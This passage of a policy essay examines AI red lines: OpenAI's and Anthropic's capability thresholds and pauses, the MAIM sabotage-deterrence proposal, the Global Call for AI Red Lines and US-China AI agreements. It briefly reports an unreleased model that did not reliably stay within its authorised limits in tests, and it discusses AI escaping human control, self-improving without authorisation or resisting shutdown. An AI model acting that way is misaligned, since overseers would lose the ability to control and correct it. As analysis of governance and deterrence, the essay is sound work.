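OpenAI has a similar policy called the Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version had two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model needed safeguards before release. A Critical one also needed them during development, and OpenAI was supposed to halt further development until it had specified those safeguards. In cybersecurity, a model was Critical if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's leaders made the decision on the advice of an internal safety group, and a board committee oversaw them.

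In August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level in cyber security. It paused internal work on the model unless that work met stricter controls. On 1 September it rated Astra Critical, and two days later it began releasing the model. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI planned to give only a small group access to the full capability.

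Crossing OpenAI's highest threshold therefore led to a short delay and a restricted product. The framework allowed work to continue with adequate safeguards, so OpenAI didn't necessarily break its rule. But OpenAI judged both whether the model was Critical and whether the safeguards were adequate, so it could admit that Astra had crossed the threshold without giving up the release.

A phrase like "cannot rule out" also makes it unclear when a threshold takes effect. Suppose a company thinks the chance that a model has crossed a threshold is 5 per cent for its first model, then 20, 45, 70 and 95 per cent for the next four. It will act on the second model if it acts as soon as the chance exceeds 10 per cent, but on the fifth if it waits until it is 90 per cent sure. It can describe the threshold in the same words either way, so outsiders can't tell whether it acted too late unless it said beforehand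 how sure it had to be.

A developer could also use both standards. It could add safeguards and restrict access once it can no longer rule out a dangerous capability, and halt only if the evidence becomes stronger.

The April 2025 framework's threshold for AI that improves itself had a different problem. A model was Critical if it amounted to a superhuman AI researcher, which is hard to define. It was also Critical if it helped OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and kept up that pace for several months. The second criterion is easier to measure, but it may be met too late. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace before confirming that it should stop. Anthropic's July definition avoids some of this delay because Anthropic can act when it expects progress to double, but an expectation is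 easier to dispute than a measurement.

### Holding back without a threshold

In September 2026, OpenAI reportedly shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI based this decision on the model's behaviour and didn't need to decide that it had crossed a new capability threshold. The decision affected the release more visibly than the Critical label had affected the release of GPT-6 Astra. But a developer probably loses less by shelving an upgrade when the previous version is already on sale.

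Anthropic also slowed down without a rule requiring it to. In November 2026 it said it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and would wait longer if it still wasn't satisfied with its security. The Straits Times reports that the company used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues, and that Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay.

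This gives some support to those who said Anthropic might still hold back after dropping the pledge. In April, thezvi promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. It is debatable whether six weeks is long enough. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. So far, both companies have mostly shown that they are sometimes willing.

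Amodei did announce one new rule, under which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Unlike a capability threshold, this rule requires no judgment about what the model can do, and an inspector with access to the company's records could check compliance.

The rule is also fairly easy to keep, which makes it easier to believe but limits what it can achieve. If a new generation of models normally takes six months, a 14-day wait would lengthen that by at most about 8 per cent. Amodei himself recommends waiting 60 to 90 days. A 90-day wait would lengthen the six months by up to about 50 per cent, and would give Anthropic a much stronger reason to rewrite the rule if its competitors didn't wait too.

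## Red lines between states over AI

A company can hold back its own models, but it can't make a foreign competitor do the same. A government can at least try, by making threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the great powers should rely on such threats. Hendrycks directs the research organisation Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

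Hendrycks and colleagues worry about superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. A state that built one and kept control of it might be able to dominate every other state, and a state that lost control of one might get everybody killed. Rivals would therefore want to stop the project either way. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to do this by sabotage, and they expect governments that foresee the sabotage to hold back from building a superintelligence. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

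The threatened responses escalate in steps, starting with spying on developers. The next step is covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants come after that, followed by missile strikes on the same places. The final step is wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI.

MAIM is therefore a graded threat, but its trigger is vague. Rivals would respond to "destabilizing" projects, and a government can expect sabotage "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk", but the government can't reliably know what its rivals believe. Altman concluded from the Cuban crisis that governments often do best with a clear demand and a vague consequence, whereas MAIM makes the demand vague and the consequence clear.

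### Would anyone carry it out?

A threat to sabotage an AI project is in one respect more credible than a threat of nuclear retaliation. Sabotage would come before the superintelligence existed, so it might still prevent the harm, whereas retaliation can't bring back a destroyed city. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM relies on pre-emption, not retaliation.

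Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government would lose 60 if a rival came to dominate it, and that sabotage has a 50% chance of preventing this. Sabotage is then worth 30 to the government, even if it has no reputation to protect. The government will go ahead unless it expects to lose more than 30 by doing so.

But the rival can make threats too. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a 2018 American policy document left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If a nuclear war would be a loss of 1,000 to the saboteur, a 2 per cent risk of one is an average loss of 20, and sabotage is still worthwhile. At 4 per cent the average loss is 40, and the saboteur should leave the project alone. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

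The lower rungs of the ladder are less dangerous to the saboteur but may achieve less. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours stopping the development of superintelligence, doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that developers watch training closely and can restore an earlier copy of a model if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have. In role-playing exercises, American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects but only slowed them down, though MIRI acknowledges that the sample is small.

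A high chance of being stopped by sabotage may not deter a government that expects an enormous benefit from superintelligence. Say superintelligence would be worth 100 to the government and the attempt costs 10. If sabotage has an 80 per cent chance of stopping the project, the attempt is still worth 20 on average, twice what it costs. Sabotage would need a success rate above 90 per cent to deter the government.

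Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A government that halts its project loses about what it would lose to sabotage, so it has little reason to halt. The threatening state could add a punishment beyond the loss of the project, which is presumably why the ladder ends in wider hostilities. MIRI thinks this would make deterrence less stable and escalation more likely.

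### Finding the line

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, and think MAIM clearly lacks four of them: the trigger is unmistakable, the victim can see the attack coming, the victim knows who launched it, and both sides understand what will follow. They are less sure about the other three, that the means of responding will survive, that the response will work, and that the weapons will stay under human control. Because AI improves gradually, they expect salami tactics, in which a state advances in steps too small to provoke a response.

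Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at what he calls an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help. If this made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would take a year. MIRI objects that this line is at about the latest point at which anyone could react.

If the line were set earlier, at the abilities that make a recursion possible, crossing it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary progress. A model that is better at programming will probably be better at AI research too. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and foreign spies would know even less. A model may also become more capable after training, when people give it better tools.

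Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because without inspections a state may not know when to carry out the threat.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that states may struggle to observe each other's progress in AI. Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than its American rivals. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for spies to report in time, or in one of many laboratories they weren't watching. Watching a laboratory is also hard to distinguish from stealing its secrets, so the spying itself could raise tensions.

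These gaps could lead a state to miss a real bid for dominance or to attack a harmless project. In Arnold's example, the United States sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and concludes that China is racing to superintelligence.

The more a government fears missing a real bid, the less evidence it will demand before acting. If it would lose 200 by being dominated and 10 by carrying out sabotage that is sure to work, it should sabotage a project whenever it sees more than a 5 per cent chance that the project is a real bid. When the chance is just above 5 per cent, about 19 in 20 of its attacks will hit harmless projects. Arnold warns that each side could feel pressure to strike first because it knows the other may reason this way.

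### How much the reply answers

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that many of these complaints are really about racing to superintelligence, which would frighten rivals whether or not anyone adopted MAIM. This fairly answers those who blame MAIM for the danger of a mistaken attack. But MAIM still depends on observing foreign projects, which remains just as hard.

Their answer to the comparison with nuclear deterrence is stronger. If sabotage comes first, the saboteur doesn't need weapons that can survive an attack. The target also doesn't have to know who sabotaged its project, since the risk of losing the project can deter it anyway. They add that MAIM can be useful even against a rival that refuses to stop, because the rival may have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres or may choose less dangerous research methods. These benefits are real but fall well short of a standoff in which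 no state dares to try.

They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid. But a slight monthly increase in how much of a laboratory's research an AI system does is harder to notice than a national blackout. They point out that laws often use vague words such as "reasonable", but laws have courts to interpret them and MAIM does not.

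MIRI also suggested that a recursion might move too quickly for rivals to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. Even if they are right, someone still has to decide when a recursion has begun. Anthropic found a similar threshold hard to apply to its own research, even with full access to its records.

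If talks fail to make the line clear, Hendrycks and Khoja expect early acts of sabotage to show a rival that it has gone too far. But *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends some cyberattacks partly because they are easy to mistake for ordinary faults, and a developer that mistakes an attack for a chip fault won't learn that it has crossed a line.

Hidden sabotage can't build a reputation either, and the upper rungs of the escalation ladder have no close precedent. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. No nuclear power is known to have bombed another's data centres to stop an AI project. A long record of hacking rivals mostly shows that a state is willing to hack them, and is weak evidence that it would bomb them.

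The credibility of the upper rungs would therefore have to depend on how much is at stake. High stakes might be enough if Press is right that leaders judge threats by power and interests, and if both governments think superintelligence could destroy them. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that governments think this yet, since most people regard training AI as normal business and firing missiles at data centres as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials understand the danger.

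### Making it safe to comply

A vague trigger also weakens the assurance that a rival will be left alone if it complies, which a threat needs in order to work. A government that expects its rival to sabotage even an ordinary AI industry has less reason to give up a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections to distinguish an ordinary industry from such a bid, perhaps by AI systems that would read a developer's code and report only whether it followed the rules. They admit that this is speculative.

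A government that complies may also fear what its rival will do with a lead in AI. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't threaten their survival, even if AI made that easy. The aim is to make those adversaries less likely to start a war to prevent the United States from getting that far ahead.

Sunk costs can demonstrate resolve, but they are of little use for showing restraint. Avoiding such a war might be worth 10 to a restrained government and 60 to an aggressive one, because the aggressive government also keeps its chance to dominate everyone else. It would then be willing to copy any sunk-cost signal that the restrained government would send.

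Tying hands is more promising in principle, but the loss from breaking the promise would have to exceed the gain from world domination. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country benefited. Foreign disapproval would matter less to a country that no longer needed anyone's cooperation. Even a sincere promise may not last, because leaders and their aims change.

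Patell and Guest therefore consider giving another party control over something valuable. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked an adversary, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. But an aggressive superpower might take the chips back by force, or be so rich by then that it didn't mind losing them.

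It could also try to build AI systems that refuse to help attack other countries. Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably, and adversaries would have to check both that the known systems were safe and that there were no secret ones. Simpler measures include giving Congress more say over the use of force and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. Each of these is weak by itself, so Patell and Guest suggest combining several.

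Fortunately, an adversary is unlikely to be certain that the worst will happen. Suppose it would go to war if it saw more than a 40 per cent chance of being destroyed. If it is sure that superintelligence brings dominance and that the United States will get it first, it will stay at peace only if it puts the chance of America abusing this power below 40 per cent. If it thinks the first two are each only 80 per cent likely, it will stay at peace as long as it puts the chance of abuse below about 62 per cent.

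### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Governments could also agree on limits instead of leaving each other to guess. Two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in September 2025. It urges governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on clear and verifiable limits, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people, including Hendrycks, have signed it.

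The organisers give examples without endorsing any particular list. Some would forbid certain uses of AI, such as letting it decide to launch nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance or having it pose as a human. Others would forbid certain kinds of AI, such as systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, or systems that people can't shut down immediately if they lose control of them.

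Some of these are much better focal points than others. "No AI may launch nuclear weapons" is all-or-nothing, much like "no gas". "Significantly improve" leaves room for argument about how much improvement is significant, especially as developers already use AI to help build its successors. The organisers report that the same six concerns, including cyberattacks and the manipulation of large populations, came up at each of their workshops. This is encouraging, but people who share a concern may still disagree about where the limit should be.

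Several months before the Call, Hendrycks and colleagues had dismissed voluntary moratoria on AI as unrealistic. They argued that an agreement without verification would be "toothless", because each side would fear the other's secret work and carry on with its own. They also thought states would break treaties that were not backed by a threat of force. Similarly, a government that crosses a red line and suffers nothing may cross the next more readily, and others may copy it.

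The organisers answer that enforcement would work at several levels. A treaty would set common rules, so companies couldn't escape them by moving abroad. National governments would license and audit advanced AI systems and punish violations. An international body modelled on the IAEA would check that companies and countries complied.

This is a good answer for companies, because a government can fine them or shut them down. But it doesn't cover what would happen to a government that broke the treaty itself or protected a company that had. The organisers cite the treaty banning chemical weapons, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. However, a state can leave things out of its declaration, as inspectors suspected Syria of doing.

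Hendrycks and Khoja propose to fill the gap with MAIM, since a state able to disable a forbidden project could enforce an agreement. The agreement could also give MAIM the clear trigger it lacks. Both would still depend on states choosing a line that outsiders can check.

### Conduct, capability and computing power

States can ban certain uses of AI, ban AI systems with certain abilities, or limit the computing power used to make them. An explainer on the website of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, illustrates the difference between banning a use and banning an ability. Under a ban on AI surveillance, a system that is able to conduct surveillance can exist, but nobody is allowed to use it for that purpose.

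| Type of line | Example | How visible a violation would be | How a state could approach it in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | No AI decision to launch nuclear weapons | Often hidden inside a military system until it acts | Keep a human in the process but give them less time and information |
| Capability | No AI that can do AI research without people | Needs tests, and a state can keep its best model secret | Improve models gradually, including after training |
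| Computing power | No data centre above a fixed size | Large sites are hard to hide, but their purpose isn't obvious | Build up to the limit, or spread the chips over several sites |

Some forbidden uses of AI are much easier to detect than others. People who receive fraudulent calls from AI systems can report them, but a foreign government can't easily see who or what makes decisions in a command bunker. Banning certain uses also does little about a system that has escaped human control, since nobody is choosing how to use it.

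A red line based on what an AI model can do is the most directly tied to the danger, but it is also the easiest to cross gradually and the hardest for other states to verify. Even a state that wants to comply may find out too late that its new model has the forbidden ability.

MIRI therefore prefers to draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that leading projects need vast data centres, which are hard to bury because they give off so much heat. The most conspicuous step in AI comes early, which gives other states more time to respond than in the nuclear case, where the most conspicuous step, a weapons test, comes last.

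An early line also restricts a lot of harmless activity, as MIRI accepts. It would delay some of AI's benefits, and it would apply to Arnold's cloud service as well as to a race to superintelligence.

The limit could also go out of date. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given model every year, a cap set at an eighth of what a dangerous model needs today would allow that model in three years. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and each new figure would be as open to haggling as Schelling's $2.0714 wage. A ban on all new advanced chip factories would be easier to recognise and hold to, but far harder to get governments to accept.

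A treaty could combine these lines. Inspectors might watch large data centres, which they can find, and test the models trained there for forbidden abilities, while governments punish forbidden uses. Crossing the computing limit could then trigger an inspection, which states would be much more willing to carry out than an attack.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a new dialogue on AI, which the American government calls "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes official statements that also promise a channel for communicating about AI incidents but name no forbidden act or penalty.

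On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings, though he said the two countries' interests wouldn't always coincide.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This extends a 2024 understanding that humans should control nuclear weapons.

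It is a fairly natural line on conduct, since "a human decides" is easier to recognise than any degree of automation. But a large operation may not count as "major", and a person who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds arguably counts as "involved". Neither country could easily check the other's compliance.

The agreement is also known largely from Bessent's account. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included it. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. That is compatible with Bessent's account but much less specific. A side that later broke the agreement could deny having made it.

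Neither president has publicly threatened to sabotage the other's AI projects. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good" and said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reports. His remarks make it harder to believe MAIM's assumption that his government regards a rival's AI research as a threat to its survival.

The incident channel could still make a mistaken attack less likely. If a data centre fails or an AI system escapes control, one government can tell the other what happened before it draws its own conclusions, though the other will have to decide whether to believe the account.
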